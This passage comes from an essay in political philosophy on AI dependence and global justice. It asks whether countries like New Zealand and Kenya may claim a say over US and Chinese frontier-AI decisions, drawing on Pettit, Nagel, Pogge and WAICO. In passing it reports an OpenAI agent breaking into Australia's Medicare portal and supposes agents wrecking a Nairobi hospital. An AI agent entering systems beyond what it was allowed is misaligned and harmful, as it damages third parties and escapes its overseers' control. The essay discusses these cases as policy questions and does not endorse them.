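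In the Carnegie study mentioned earlier, Winter-Levy and his co-authors focus on the gap between *F* and *A*, which they call the "frontier premium". They combine a large or small gap with fast or slow progress to get four possible worlds, named Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast, and the gap is large because the leading companies have learned to stop others from copying their models and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington then has the motive and the ability to keep the best systems to itself. Allies might still obtain them for some government agencies, but the public would mostly have to do without.

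If *F* in New Zealand's case rose to 300 and *A* to 100, New Zealand would be much better off than before, with or without American models. But *H* would rise from 50 to 220. A country can therefore gain from AI every year while the supplying state's hold over it grows.

### Guarantees, alternatives and a part in the decision

A government in this position could ask for guaranteed access, look for other suppliers, or claim a part in decisions about access.

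A guarantee from Anthropic alone would not be worth much, because in June the company had to obey a Commerce Department order that it thought was a mistake. A promise from the US government would be worth more. But if Washington could break it without consequences, New Zealand would be like a slave whose master has promised to stay kind. New Zealand could plan with more confidence and would have grounds for complaint if the promise proved worthless, but it would still depend on the goodwill of the United States.

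The guarantee would change the relationship itself if an independent tribunal could make the United States pay compensation for breaking it. If the tribunal could award New Zealand its full loss of 50, a US threat to cut off access would lose its force. The third condition would then fail, at least for the models the agreement covered. An agreement that covered only today's models would lose much of its value as new ones appeared.

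Alternative suppliers weaken the second condition. The cheapest alternatives are open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. A New Zealand hospital with a copy on its own computers can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides. Brookings recommends keeping such models as a fallback and designing systems that customers can move between suppliers. It accepts that middle powers will continue to depend on others, and aims only to keep that dependence from turning into subordination. For New Zealand, portable systems might cut *C* from 20 to 5 and reduce *H* to 35. If open models also improved enough to raise *A* to 90, *H* would fall to 15, and the United States would have little hold over New Zealand.

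This works only while the alternatives stay close to the frontier. With *F* at 300 and *A* at 100, portable systems would reduce *H* only from 220 to 205. The alternatives may also depend on the same government. Noetra, a Japanese project that develops models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 chips from Nvidia, so American export rules could hold it back. Many of the best cheap open-weight models are Chinese. Nobody can recall copies that users have already downloaded, but the developers can stop publishing new versions.

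The United States may also try to make switching harder. Brookings describes a draft US State Department letter that Reuters reported on in August 2026. The letter would tell 35 governments that members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with the group's. The likely target was a cooperation organisation that China had launched in July, but the wording could also cover a joint project among middle powers. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send the letter.

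Having a say in a decision doesn't make a state less dependent, but it can make the supplier accountable for what it does. How much this helps depends on how much say the state has. If the Commerce Department had warned New Zealand in June, New Zealand could have prepared, and if the department had consulted New Zealand, it might have found a narrower restriction. In either case, the department could still have done whatever it liked.

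A veto over withdrawals would end that freedom, but if Fable's safeguards really had failed, it would also have let New Zealand keep a dangerous model on sale around the world, leaving other countries subject to its decision. A vote avoids this, though it doesn't help much if the same states always win.

Pettit's work on democracy suggests another possibility. He thinks citizens must be able to challenge their government's decisions before impartial bodies that can make it change them. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the United States could suspend a model at once in an emergency, but it would then have to justify the suspension to a body that the dependent states helped to run and that could overturn it. New Zealand would still lose some cases, but it would no longer depend on American goodwill, even if there were no good alternative to American models.

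Good alternatives, an enforceable guarantee, or a real share of control over withdrawals of access can each end a state's domination. Lower prices, unenforceable promises and consultation only make domination easier to bear. A claim not to be dominated therefore doesn't always amount to a claim to a say, because a state that can easily switch to another system doesn't need one.

### Is this any different from ordinary trade?

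Every country depends on foreigners for something. New Zealand doesn't build airliners or make most of the medicines it uses, and few people think this gives it a claim to help run Boeing or Pfizer. If dependence on AI is domination, then most of world trade seems to be domination too.

Most trade does not meet all three conditions. An airline that quarrels with Boeing can buy from Airbus, and patients can often take another company's drug. Where supply is concentrated and a government can cut it off at will, republicans should accept that the buyer is dominated. European countries that relied on Russian gas for heating had good reason to fear such a cutoff before 2022. Dependence on frontier AI is similar if the alternatives are much worse, but if they are nearly as good, buyers can switch as airlines can.

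Another version of the objection is that the leading states also depend on others. American AI companies need Dutch machines and South Korean memory chips, so the US government has a reason not to treat those countries badly. Brookings values this mutual dependence as a reason for restraint but advises against using it as a threat. Pettit also regarded reciprocal power as one way to reduce domination, but he preferred legal limits because people who protect themselves with threats may have to carry them out. Reciprocal power also protects only those who have it, and New Zealand and Malawi, unlike the Netherlands, can do the United States little harm.

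Self-interest also restrains Washington more generally. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) points out that the June order risked discouraging foreign governments and companies from building on American AI. That risk makes frequent cut-offs unlikely. But republican theorists do not think a slave is free because his owner has a financial reason to keep him healthy.

An American official could also deny that refusing to sell something counts as interference. Pettit argued in 1997 that whether it does depends on what people can normally expect. In his example, a pharmacist who will sell an urgently needed medicine only at an extortionate price interferes with the patient, because she is left worse off than she could expect to be. By this standard, withdrawing Fable from paying customers looks like interference, but Anthropic's decision not to sell Mythos Preview to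 the public doesn't, because nobody had reason to expect to be able to buy it.

A customer's claim is limited. New Zealand may have a claim to a share of control over how and when the United States withdraws a model that New Zealand's hospitals rely on, but it does not follow that New Zealand has a claim to help decide whether Anthropic trains the next one.

A model that is good at hacking raises a different problem, because it can give the US government power over countries that never buy it. If the National Security Agency can use such a model to enter New Zealand's networks, New Zealand can't escape that power by choosing another supplier. It could use other models to defend itself, but if those weren't good enough, only limits on how the United States develops or uses the model would help. In this case the republican argument does apply to decisions about training, but only for models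 that add to such power, which excludes a model that only translates.

The same reasoning applies to nuclear weapons. The United States has been able to destroy New Zealand for decades, and New Zealanders have never had a vote on the American arsenal. A critic could conclude that the argument would entitle states to too much. A republican would reply that the United States has dominated New Zealand all along, and that having no remedy for one such power is a poor reason to accept another.

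## Where the two kinds of claim stop being distinct

New Zealand's complaint about being at another state's mercy fits neither side of Nagel's line between humanitarian claims and claims of justice. New Zealanders aren't asking for help in serious need, and they don't have to share a government with Americans to make the complaint. Australia's objection to the break-in at its Medicare portal doesn't fit either side, for the same reasons. Since so many claims fall between the two kinds, Nagel may have drawn the line in the wrong place, or it may sort fewer claims than he supposed.

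### When the helper caused the need

Singer thinks people must help because they can, while Thomas Pogge argues in *World Poverty and Human Rights* that rich countries must act because they helped cause the poverty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pogge considers an economic order unjust if it foreseeably leaves many people without what their human rights require and if feasible changes would prevent this. In his view, countries that impose such an order must reform it.

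The resulting claim has features of both kinds. It is a claim to food, medicine and safety, which humanitarian aid usually provides, but the poor would receive them as redress for a wrong rather than as charity. Pogge's argument doesn't require a shared state, because even Nagel agrees that people have basic rights against strangers.

Suppose an American company sells a model that answers phone calls for a tenth of what Kenyan call centres charge, and 10,000 Kenyans lose their jobs. The company helped cause this, but businesses don't usually owe anything to rivals they outsell. Under Pogge's test, the trade rules matter more than the company's conduct. Suppose the United States had pressed Kenya into a trade agreement that forbids taxes on foreign AI services, and that such a tax would have paid for training that got 5,000 of the workers other jobs. If both governments knew this when they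 signed, the agreement foreseeably and avoidably left those 5,000 people without work.

Perhaps 1,500 of them can no longer afford food or medicine. They have a claim under Pogge's argument because it concerns human rights. The other 3,500 may think the agreement unfair, but they need a different argument.

The example assumes the figure of 5,000. In practice, somebody would have to show what would have happened under other rules. The training might have failed, or the call centres might have lost the work to cheaper ones elsewhere. *Equality, Procedural Justice, and the World Trade Organization* (Chilton and Davis, 2012) notes that the philosopher Mathias Risse doubts whether Pogge can show what would have happened for the world economy. This difficulty is serious for claims about jobs but less so for claims about security. If criminals use an American model to shut down a hospital in Nairobi,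 investigators may be able to trace the attack without any theory of world trade.

Job losses also tend to have many causes, including the company, its customers and both governments. The political theorist Iris Marion Young thought that everyone who takes part in a process that produces injustice shares responsibility for changing it, even if nobody is to blame. According to *Reading Notes*, a student's summary of her 2006 article, people can meet this responsibility only by acting together, and the victims share it too. On her view, Kenyan workers would help design the remedy, though she gives no rule for how much anyone must pay. In *Public Reason*, a philosophy journal, Uwe Steinhoff criticises Pogge's "leap from state to individual responsibility", but this criticism doesn't apply to a claim by Kenya against the United States, because that claim is between states.

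A defender of the line can accept most of this. Nagel holds that only members of a state can claim fair shares and democratic government. Redress is neither, and a claim to it extends only as far as the damage. *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice* (2016), a paper critical of Nagel, points out that if a company injures both bystanders and its own employees, the employees have no priority in compensation. Likewise, a Nairobi hospital can have as good a claim to redress as an American hospital hit by the same attack, although Kenyans have no vote in American elections.

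But Pogge asks for reform as well as redress. If the trade agreement keeps doing harm, somebody has to decide which clause to change. Kenya knows more about its call centres than the United States does, and it has less reason to dismiss every change as impractical. That supports consulting Kenya on the rules for taxing AI services, or letting it renegotiate them, but not giving it a say in whether the company trains another model, unless the training itself does the harm.

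### Refusing to build institutions

If only shared institutions create claims to fair terms, a powerful state has a reason to avoid such institutions. The United States and China reached their understanding about military AI orally, and neither has explained how it would work. They may well have had other reasons, but the vaguer an arrangement is, the harder it is for anyone else to claim a place in it. On Nagel's view, a government that keeps its arrangements vague wrongs nobody, because nobody has a duty to enter a shared order.

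Near the end of his essay, Nagel considers how global justice might come about. *Nagel's Theory of an Illegitimate Global Power Regime* (Ella, 2023), a student essay, quotes his observation that within states "illegitimacy preceded legitimacy". Rulers gathered power first. Their subjects then demanded a say in how they used it, which was possible because there was someone to demand it from. Nagel expects a global authority to develop in the same order, starting with unjust institutions that the most powerful states find tolerable.

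This would be strange advice for non-leading states. Suppose the United States and China set up a joint office that licensed every frontier training run and consulted nobody else. Kenya would have no more say than it has now, but it would have one office to petition or defy instead of two governments and a dozen companies. On Nagel's account, if the office asserted authority over Kenyans, they might even gain their first claim of justice against it.

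Ella doubts that the history of states applies to the world as a whole. The American colonists broke away from British rule instead of reforming it, and they won with help from France, Spain and the Netherlands. If the rich countries all benefited from a global regime, nobody would have a reason to help rebels against it. A reader of the essay suggests the French Revolution as a closer parallel, since the French replaced the regime in their own country.

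Ella's point about allies still matters for AI. At present, a state that Washington shuts out can turn to Beijing. A joint office would remove that option, and non-leading states that supported it might find they had helped create a power nobody could contest.

Nagel's remark also creates a problem for his theory. He presumably thinks just global institutions would be good, since otherwise there would be little reason to tolerate unjust ones on the way to them. *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice* considers a revision of his view, on which arbitrary inequalities are bad everywhere but unjust only where somebody is responsible for them. Under that revision, people would already have some reason to create a common authority, and Nagel would have conceded most of what cosmopolitans want.

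He can answer that something may be good without anyone having a right to it. It might be good for a town to found a university, but until it does, nobody can complain of being refused admission. This is a fair answer for a state that keeps to itself, but a poor one for a state that already exercises power over outsiders, as the United States does when it tells a Malaysian data centre which customers to serve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miriam Ronzoni thinks philosophers should ask whether the way states use their power over one another calls for common institutions, even where none exist. If it does, the United States has to justify refusing to build them.

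### Leaving a shared order

A state that already shares an order with outsiders can try to end its duties to them by leaving. Ypi, Goodin and Christian Barry (2009), in *Associative Duties, Global Justice, and the Colonies*, examine the largest example, the end of colonial rule. They work out what follows from theories like Blake's and Nagel's. If people owe one another fair shares because they live under the same political power, then the British owed fair shares to Malawians while Britain ruled Malawi, despite the distance between them. According to *Reading Notes*, it also makes no difference whether a colonial power ruled directly or through local officials.

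Ypi and colleagues argue that some of these duties outlast colonial rule, just as a divorce doesn't entitle one spouse to keep the whole house. *Reading Notes* lists three reasons. The former ruler still has to make up for denying the colony self-determination and for failing to provide fair shares while it ruled. If it kept too much of what the two peoples produced together, it also has to share that fairly.

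The argument gives uneven results when applied to AI. Malawi's claim is against Britain, which is not a leading state. The Philippines has a claim against a leading state, the United States, which ruled it until 1946. But that claim is to a fair share of wealth, and the United States could meet it with money or schools as well as with AI.

The general point applies better here. Suppose Singapore polices the chip trade for Pax Silica for five years, and the United States then dissolves the group to keep more chips for itself. Singapore could still claim a fair return on the security it helped provide.

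A defender of Nagel's line can treat these duties as debts. A debt can outlast the relationship that produced it and ends once it is paid, whereas a vote normally lasts as long as membership does. A divorced woman may be able to claim half the house, but not a say in where her former husband works. So Singapore could demand payment without having any say over American chip policy. The reply is sound, but anyone who makes it must accept that a leading state can't cancel a claim of justice by closing the institution that created it.

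### A minimum that depends on the attackers

Humanitarian claims are supposed to end once people have enough, however much others have. But for some goods, what counts as enough depends on what others have. Adam Smith's example was a linen shirt. The Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but a labourer in eighteenth-century England would have been ashamed to appear in public without one.

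Computer security works in a similar way. Let *A* be the strength of attackers and *D* the strength of a hospital network's defence, and suppose that the chance of a serious attack succeeding is

*A* / (*A* + *D*).

Suppose also that a hospital is acceptably safe if no more than 20% of serious attacks succeed. It then needs a defence at least four times as strong as its attackers. The table uses invented figures to show what happens to Kenyan hospitals when attackers get a much better model.

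| Situation | Attackers' strength | Kenya's defence | Chance an attack succeeds | Defence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | 20 | 80 | 20% | 80 |
| Attackers get the new model | 80 | 80 | 50% | 320 |
| Kenya gets an older model | 80 | 160 | 33% | 320 |
| Kenya gets the new model too | 80 | 320 | 20% | 320 |

Kenya's defence is 80 in both the first row and the second. Nobody took anything from Kenya, but 80 used to be exactly enough and is now a quarter of what it needs. A donor who had brought Kenya up to 80 and considered the job done would have to resume aid. An older model would help, but a third of attacks would still succeed.

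The natural reply is that the minimum hasn't changed. Kenya has a claim to the same 20% limit as before the new model, but now needs a stronger defence to stay within it. Amartya Sen said much the same about poverty. What people must be able to do, such as appear in public without shame, can stay fixed while the goods they need to do it depend on what others have. On this reading, Kenya has a threshold claim after all, so once its defence reaches 320, it can't complain if American networks are even better protected.

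That works if safety means a low chance that any single attack succeeds, but not quite if it means few successful attacks a year, because attackers can choose their targets. Suppose they make 100 attacks a year on Kenya and the United States, divided in proportion to the chance of success in each country. If both have a defence of 320, each suffers 50 attacks, of which 10 succeed. If the United States raises its defence to 720, attacks there succeed only 10% of the time. Attackers now make two-thirds of their attempts on Kenya, where about 13 succeed. The total number of successful attacks falls from 20 to about 17, but Kenya is worse off. Its claim now depends on how well defended the United States is, which makes it partly comparative.

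A leading state could protect Kenya by helping it build a better defence or by keeping the new model away from attackers, since Kenya's old defence is enough if the attackers stay at 20. Either method would meet Kenya's need, so that need alone doesn't entitle it to choose between them. But if a new defence takes three months to install, Kenya needs at least three months' notice before attackers are likely to get the model. It therefore has a claim to be informed, and a good case for being consulted about the timing of a release. Each stronger model raises the same issue, so giving Kenya software once wouldn't settle it.

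Rawls's theory leaves room for a comparative claim too. His duty of assistance ends at a threshold, but he thought inequality between peoples could still be unjust because of its effects on relations between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that a gap might be too large if it kept a poorer people from negotiating treaties as an equal, or tempted a richer one to interfere in its affairs. Rawls would have thought this unlikely among well-governed peoples. But if one side can use a hacking model to read the other's confidential papers, good institutions alone won't make them equals in negotiations.

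### Between aid and equality

In *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?*, Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel argue that outsiders can be owed more than humanitarian help but less than full equality. Under what they call strong statism, a view they attribute to Nagel, people who don't share a state owe one another only humanitarian help. Under weak statism, duties of equality arise only among people who share a state, but lesser duties of justice can extend beyond it.

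Cohen and Sabel call this intermediate duty "inclusion". A body that includes people hears them, gives them reasons for its decisions and gives their interests some weight, though not necessarily equal weight. They suggest that this duty might arise when an international body is responsible for providing something people badly need, when countries cooperate under rules that greatly affect the people who live under them, or when people in one country depend heavily on decisions that others make.

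Their examples include the International Labour Organization and the World Trade Organization (WTO). The first exists to improve working conditions, so it would need a good reason to help garment workers in Vietnam and ignore those in Bangladesh. Governments can't realistically refuse the WTO's rules, because a country that left could lose access to world markets. Cohen and Sabel, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, say that opting out "is not a real option" and conclude that the WTO in effect makes rules for the citizens of its member states.

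Nagel replies that the WTO lacks the kind of authority a state has over individuals. Walton (2009), in *Justice, Authority, and the World Order*, asks what Nagel means by authority. If it means power that citizens have authorised, then a tyrant who starves his people to build monuments to himself has no authority, and his rule raises no question of justice. *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), a set of Pomona College course notes, records a similar worry from a professor and one other member of the class. They wondered whether Nagel's argument weakens the case for equality under a monarchy, because subjects there are less responsible for the rules. Walton thinks authority more plausibly means enforcing rules that people have no choice but to obey. He argues that the WTO has authority in this sense too.

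No AI body fits Cohen and Sabel's conditions as well as the WTO does. The US Bureau of Industry and Security comes closest, although it belongs to a single government. It controls who may obtain advanced American chips, and a Malaysian data centre that depends on them can't realistically opt out of its rules. Malaysia joined the WTO but never agreed to this arrangement. By Cohen and Sabel's reasoning, the Bureau probably owes Malaysians inclusion, and inviting comments on a rule after it had taken effect was not a good way to provide it.

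Members of Pax Silica cooperate, but each keeps its own laws. If Washington stopped members from joining rival groups, as the draft State Department letter proposed, the group would start to look more like the WTO. The dialogue between the United States and China makes no rules for third countries. The United Nations scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, assesses evidence but does not regulate.

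Anthropic is a company, but for part of 2026 it acted rather like a body responsible for something people badly need. It chose who could use Mythos Preview to repair their software, and so influenced whose systems would be protected first. To include Kenyan hospitals, it would have had to tell them the criteria and let them apply, as security teams have been able to do since October.

These conditions are harder to apply to training. OpenAI's training runs don't distribute anything to Kenyans or make rules for them. Only dependence on other people's decisions could apply, and only if what OpenAI trains makes a large difference to Kenyans' safety. Kenyans could then claim a hearing, but it would again be difficult to decide who is affected and by how much.

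Nagel rejects the idea of lesser duties of this kind. *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice* quotes his doubt that trade rules trigger the demands of justice "even in diluted form", and he also doubts that anyone can work out a theory of different levels of responsibility. It is hard to say how much cooperation should earn how much inclusion, but cities manage something similar without an exact formula. When a developer wants to build a tower, the council votes, the neighbours get notice and a chance to object, and people across town may get neither.

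Chilton and Davis also think that no single principle of equality fits every international body, and they propose looking at what each body might do wrong. If a body could coerce or deceive people, it should have procedures to protect them, and treating the parties equally in those procedures can be a good way to provide that protection. In *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance*, Stewart (2014) asks for more. He wants equal regard for the interests of everyone concerned, and he treats participation and accountability as separate remedies. A Malaysian company might participate by commenting before the Bureau adopts a chip rule, or hold the Bureau to account by challenging the rule afterwards.

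### Redress and security without an equal vote

The best defence of Nagel's distinction is that outsiders can have a right to redress and security, but that this right does not give them an equal vote. Suppose that after the Medicare breach the United States had compensated Australia in full, made OpenAI monitor its agents during training and promised to report any future incident within hours. Australians might still want a vote on OpenAI's next training run, but they would need a reason other than the breach.

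There is also a reason to give members more control than outsiders. *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice* suggests that a company's employees may have a special standing to demand that it avoid harm, because they may have to bear the cost of putting it right. Americans are in a similar position. If OpenAI's agents wrecked a Nairobi hospital and the US government paid for a new one, American taxpayers would bear the cost whether or not they had approved of the training run. Kenyans would not, so they would not have this reason to control the US government.

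But this holds only if the United States pays and money can repair the damage. If the attack killed patients, or if the United States refused to pay, Kenyans would bear most of the loss. In a worldwide catastrophe, Americans and Kenyans would both bear the loss, so bearing it would no longer be a reason to give Americans alone a vote.

A right to redress also means little if whoever caused the harm decides what to pay. An employer who could set wages after his workers had done the work would treat what he owed them as a gift. Kenya would need an impartial body to hear its claim about the hospital, and the same chance as the United States to present evidence and help choose the judges. That would make the two countries equals in the hearing, but it would not give Kenya a vote on what OpenAI trains.

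Outsiders can claim redress as a right, so Nagel's line doesn't separate rights from charity. It also doesn't separate claims that end at a fixed level from those that depend on what others have, as the hospital example shows. Some outsiders also have a claim to be informed or consulted. The line still marks off people who live under a common political authority, because only they can demand an equal vote and ask whether its laws as a whole treat them fairly. Anyone who accepts the all-affected principle will reject even this limit, but the arguments from redress, refusal, moving minimums and inclusion don't prove that principle. Without it, Kenya has to show the ground of each claim separately, such as a damaged hospital, a new danger or a harmful treaty clause, while an American citizen can vote without showing any harm.

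## The case for leaving decisions with the leading states

Many people in Washington would see nothing wrong with that difference between Kenyans and Americans. American companies built the models, American law governs those companies, and adding more decision-makers might make everyone less safe. If Kenya asked for a say in the release of a model that is good at hacking, the United States could answer that Kenya has no claim, that it has a claim but something else matters more, or that it has a claim but can't have as much say as it wants.

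People who appeal to ownership and self-government deny that outside states have a claim to a say. Those who warn of a less scrupulous rival usually argue that this danger outweighs the claim. Concerns about secrecy, speed and the reliability of global bodies mostly limit what form a say could take, though people who raise them often treat them as settling whether outside states should have one at all.

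### What the US government says

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive AI. In July the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which proposes exporting complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, to countries willing to join an American alliance. The plan also criticises international bodies for promoting burdensome rules and letting Chinese companies influence standards.

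Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, was blunter, telling the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. He repeated his rejection of global governance at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. That month the United States was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The panel only assesses evidence, so the United States evidently objects even to bodies that would have no control over AI.

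The US government does negotiate about AI when it can choose its partners, as it did with China in September and with the members of Pax Silica. It mainly offers its partners American products and a place in a secure supply chain.

### What China offers

China presents itself as the more inclusive of the two. It proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi called the organization an answer to the Global South (the world's developing countries). At the same event, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI could not be left to a few countries or companies and that "every nation needs a seat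 at the table".

Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, and pledged cooperation with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League and the African Union, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also objected to stretching the idea of national security in AI and to putting one country's security above others'. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* describes these objections as a rebuke of American policy.

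WAICO's rules give small states more formal weight than anything Washington has proposed. Anna Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), an opinion article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes them. Any state may join, and the organisation deals only with civilian uses of AI. Each member has one vote on its council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. By 12 August China counted 38 founding members. If all of them voted, 26 could pass a decision that China opposed.

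But they would vote only on WAICO's own work. Sytnik lists its tasks as coordinating standards, training specialists, running joint projects and matching supply with demand. None of these would let Indonesia vote on what a Chinese developer trains or releases. She also points out that the headquarters is in Shanghai, that the agreement doesn't limit one donor's share of the funding, and that it includes neither a permanent independent scientific body nor binding arbitration.

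WAICO was still taking shape in late November 2026. China was the first to ratify the agreement, and its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said it would keep working to make the organisation operational, as Xinhua's Chinese service reported on 9 November. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but Russia's decree took effect the same day, so the date may not apply to the whole treaty. Iran attended a first WAICO summit in Beijing and asked for fair and affordable access to models and computing power, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

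No member of the G7 or the EU has joined Waico. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join.

The United States and China differ less in practice than in their speeches. The United States offers its partners technology, while China offers training and a vote in WAICO, which has no evident power over Chinese developers. Both governments keep the decisions about their own companies. Even so, WAICO would give Laos a permanent forum for raising objections, which it lacks in Washington.

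### Ownership

OpenAI's investors and engineers put in money and work that could easily have produced nothing. If they had never tried, there would be no OpenAI model for Kenyans to object to. Nozick makes a similar point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where he imagines a medical researcher who makes a new drug from materials that anyone can get and sells it only on his own terms. The researcher deprives nobody of anything, because the drug wouldn't exist without him.

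This argument is a good answer to a government that wants to direct what OpenAI builds. Kenya, for example, can offer to pay the company for a better tutor in Swahili, but it can't order the company to make one.

Ownership is a poor answer to a complaint about danger. Nozick himself says that owning a knife entitles me to leave it where I like, but not in your chest. Australia's complaint about its Medicare portal was about danger, and OpenAI's ownership of the agent does not settle it, just as a man's ownership of explosives does not settle his neighbour's complaint about them.

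Ownership is also an awkward argument for leaving decisions with leading *states*. If paying for a technology entitles people to direct it, control belongs to shareholders, and one of OpenAI's largest is SoftBank, a Japanese company. The argument would also have counted against the US government in June 2026, when it told Anthropic whom the company could supply. Most people think a government may override owners to protect the public. If they are right, owning a model is not enough reason to reject a foreigner's concern about safety.

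### Self-government

Americans have a better argument from democracy. They live near the data centres, pay for the regulators and can vote out the politicians who appoint those regulators. If the world voted on decisions about companies in California, Americans would be a small minority, whether each person or each state had an equal vote. Foreigners could then repeal an AI testing law that Americans had campaigned for years to pass.

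But every people has a right to govern itself, including Australians. They elected a government to run their health service, and an American company's agent got into the service's computers. If the right to self-government protects Americans' control over what happens in America, it must protect Australians' control over their own country too. When one activity affects both countries, that right doesn't justify leaving the whole decision to either one.

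The principle also allows agreements. When the American government promises to notify Australia before a risky test, it is governing itself, as it does whenever it signs a treaty. Consultation leaves it even more control. The argument is strong against giving foreigners an equal vote on American law, and stronger against giving them a veto, but it offers little reason to deny them a right to be informed or consulted.

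The argument also depends on American citizens being in control now. But OpenAI decided for itself to release Astra, so people who care about self-government have as much reason to press Congress for a law as to keep foreigners out of such decisions.

### Secrecy

Sharing a dangerous model widely would be reckless. Suppose each government with a copy of the model's weights, the files needed to run it, has a 1% chance each year of having them stolen. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen in a given year is 1% with one holder, 14% with 15, 32% with 38 and 86% with all 193 members of the UN. Nobody can take back a stolen copy. Some governments might themselves use the model against their neighbours or their own critics.

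A state can have a say without holding the weights, though. The table gives some other things it might ask for.

| What outsiders would receive | What an attacker could do with it | Who could safely have it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Run the model and remove its safeguards | Almost nobody |
| Unrepaired flaws the model has found | Attack the software at once | Those who must repair it |
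| Detailed test results | Learn where the safeguards fail | A few vetted experts |
| A general description and release date | Guess when new attacks will be possible | Most governments |
| Notice that an agent has entered a system | Very little, once the owner has closed the gap | The owner and its government |

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it alerted every government to the model's abilities without revealing where the unpatched flaws were. Similarly, OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal gave Australia nothing a thief could use to build a model.

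Notifying other governments about a model can reveal that a capability is achievable. Once the United States had dropped an atomic bomb in 1945, every other government knew that such a bomb could work, and a warning about a secret model might similarly encourage a rival. Companies usually announce their models anyway, so telling other governments a few weeks earlier would add little to this danger. The worry is more serious for a model that the company means to keep secret.

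Consultation needs more information than a warning does. If Kenya knows only that a model is "good at hacking", it can't say much about whether the safeguards are adequate. A Kenyan expert could read the test results at the developer's office without taking a copy home, but Kenya would have to find one, and the developer would have to trust her.

Secrecy doesn't last long in any case. Ball (2025) estimates in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that AI methods become around 400% more efficient each year. He expects a capability that is expensive today to cost about a tenth as much within roughly 12 months, so many more people will be able to afford it. Hospitals could use those months to repair their systems, but only if someone has told them about the capability.

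### Speed and small groups

Governments also have practical reasons to keep discussions small. Adan set them out in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, a post for the AI policy research group GovAI shortly before Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit.

Small groups of similar countries agree faster, and more members can delay or derail an agreement. A few countries host nearly all the leading AI companies, so an agreement among them may deal with most of the risk. Rules written by a small group can also spread later. The EU's data protection law influenced laws around the world, and a plan for a global minimum tax that began in OECD and G20 talks grew to include more than 130 countries.

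Adan grants that these reasons have some merit but thinks they underrate what outsiders can do. As AI capabilities spread, a single country can undermine the rules, for example by failing to stop someone from publishing software that helps design biological weapons. She also thinks countries are more likely to follow rules if they were involved early. She cites two agreements led by rich countries, one on investment and one on counterfeit goods, and suggests that both failed because the countries left out distrusted them. These examples are weaker than they look, because opposition inside rich countries was a large part of why the agreements failed. France withdrew from the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012.

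Her warning about rival coalitions has held up better. She thought that if Western countries left out the Global South, others would fill the gap, and noted that the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, had just announced an AI study group at China's prompting. Three years later China had founded WAICO, though it might have done so even if the West had included the Global South. Countries have also not divided neatly between the two camps. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and WAICO in July, while Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, is considering an invitation to WAICO, according to Sytnik. India has stayed out of WAICO.

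Most of these replies appeal to the interests of the leading states. They are good reasons to invite Kenya, whose data labellers know things about AI that officials in Washington don't, but only while Kenya is useful. Only Adan's last reply, which applies the all-affected principle to rules on AI, would help a country with nothing to offer.

The delay from giving outside states a say depends on the form it takes. A treaty that needs 193 signatures could take years. But if OpenAI sent Kenya a summary of a new model when testing began, and accepted comments for two weeks while testing continued, it wouldn't have to delay the release.

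### The less scrupulous rival

The hardest argument to answer is that consulting other states could let a rival catch up. Suppose the United States leads China by six months and trains two models a year. If it has to spend a month consulting other states before each training run, and China consults nobody, its lead disappears in three years. The states it consulted might then have to deal with a leading power that listened to them even less. A veto would be worse, because a government that depended on Chinese loans could block American releases while Chinese developers continued as before.

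That is a strong case against a general veto and long delays. It doesn't count against consultation while the company is testing anyway, because that wouldn't shorten the six-month lead.

People who make this argument usually claim to be protecting other countries as well as their own, so it is odd not to ask those countries whether they want protection. Seven of the eleven BRICS members have signed the WAICO agreement, including Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia. They may have signed mainly for the training places, but they don't seem to see China as a danger that America must save them from no matter what. Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States. If both governments act on it, they get the race that Rendall and colleagues warn against.

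Still, the argument could hold in an emergency. Suppose American officials learn that a hostile state is about to attack hospitals around the world, and the only defence is a new model that must be released tonight. Nobody should insist on consulting Kenya first. The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to keep warm. The hiker does nothing wrong, yet he owes the owner for the furniture. Kenya's claim would survive in a similar way, and Kenya could still expect a warning as soon as possible, an explanation afterwards and compensation if the model damaged its networks.

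### Whom to trust with the power

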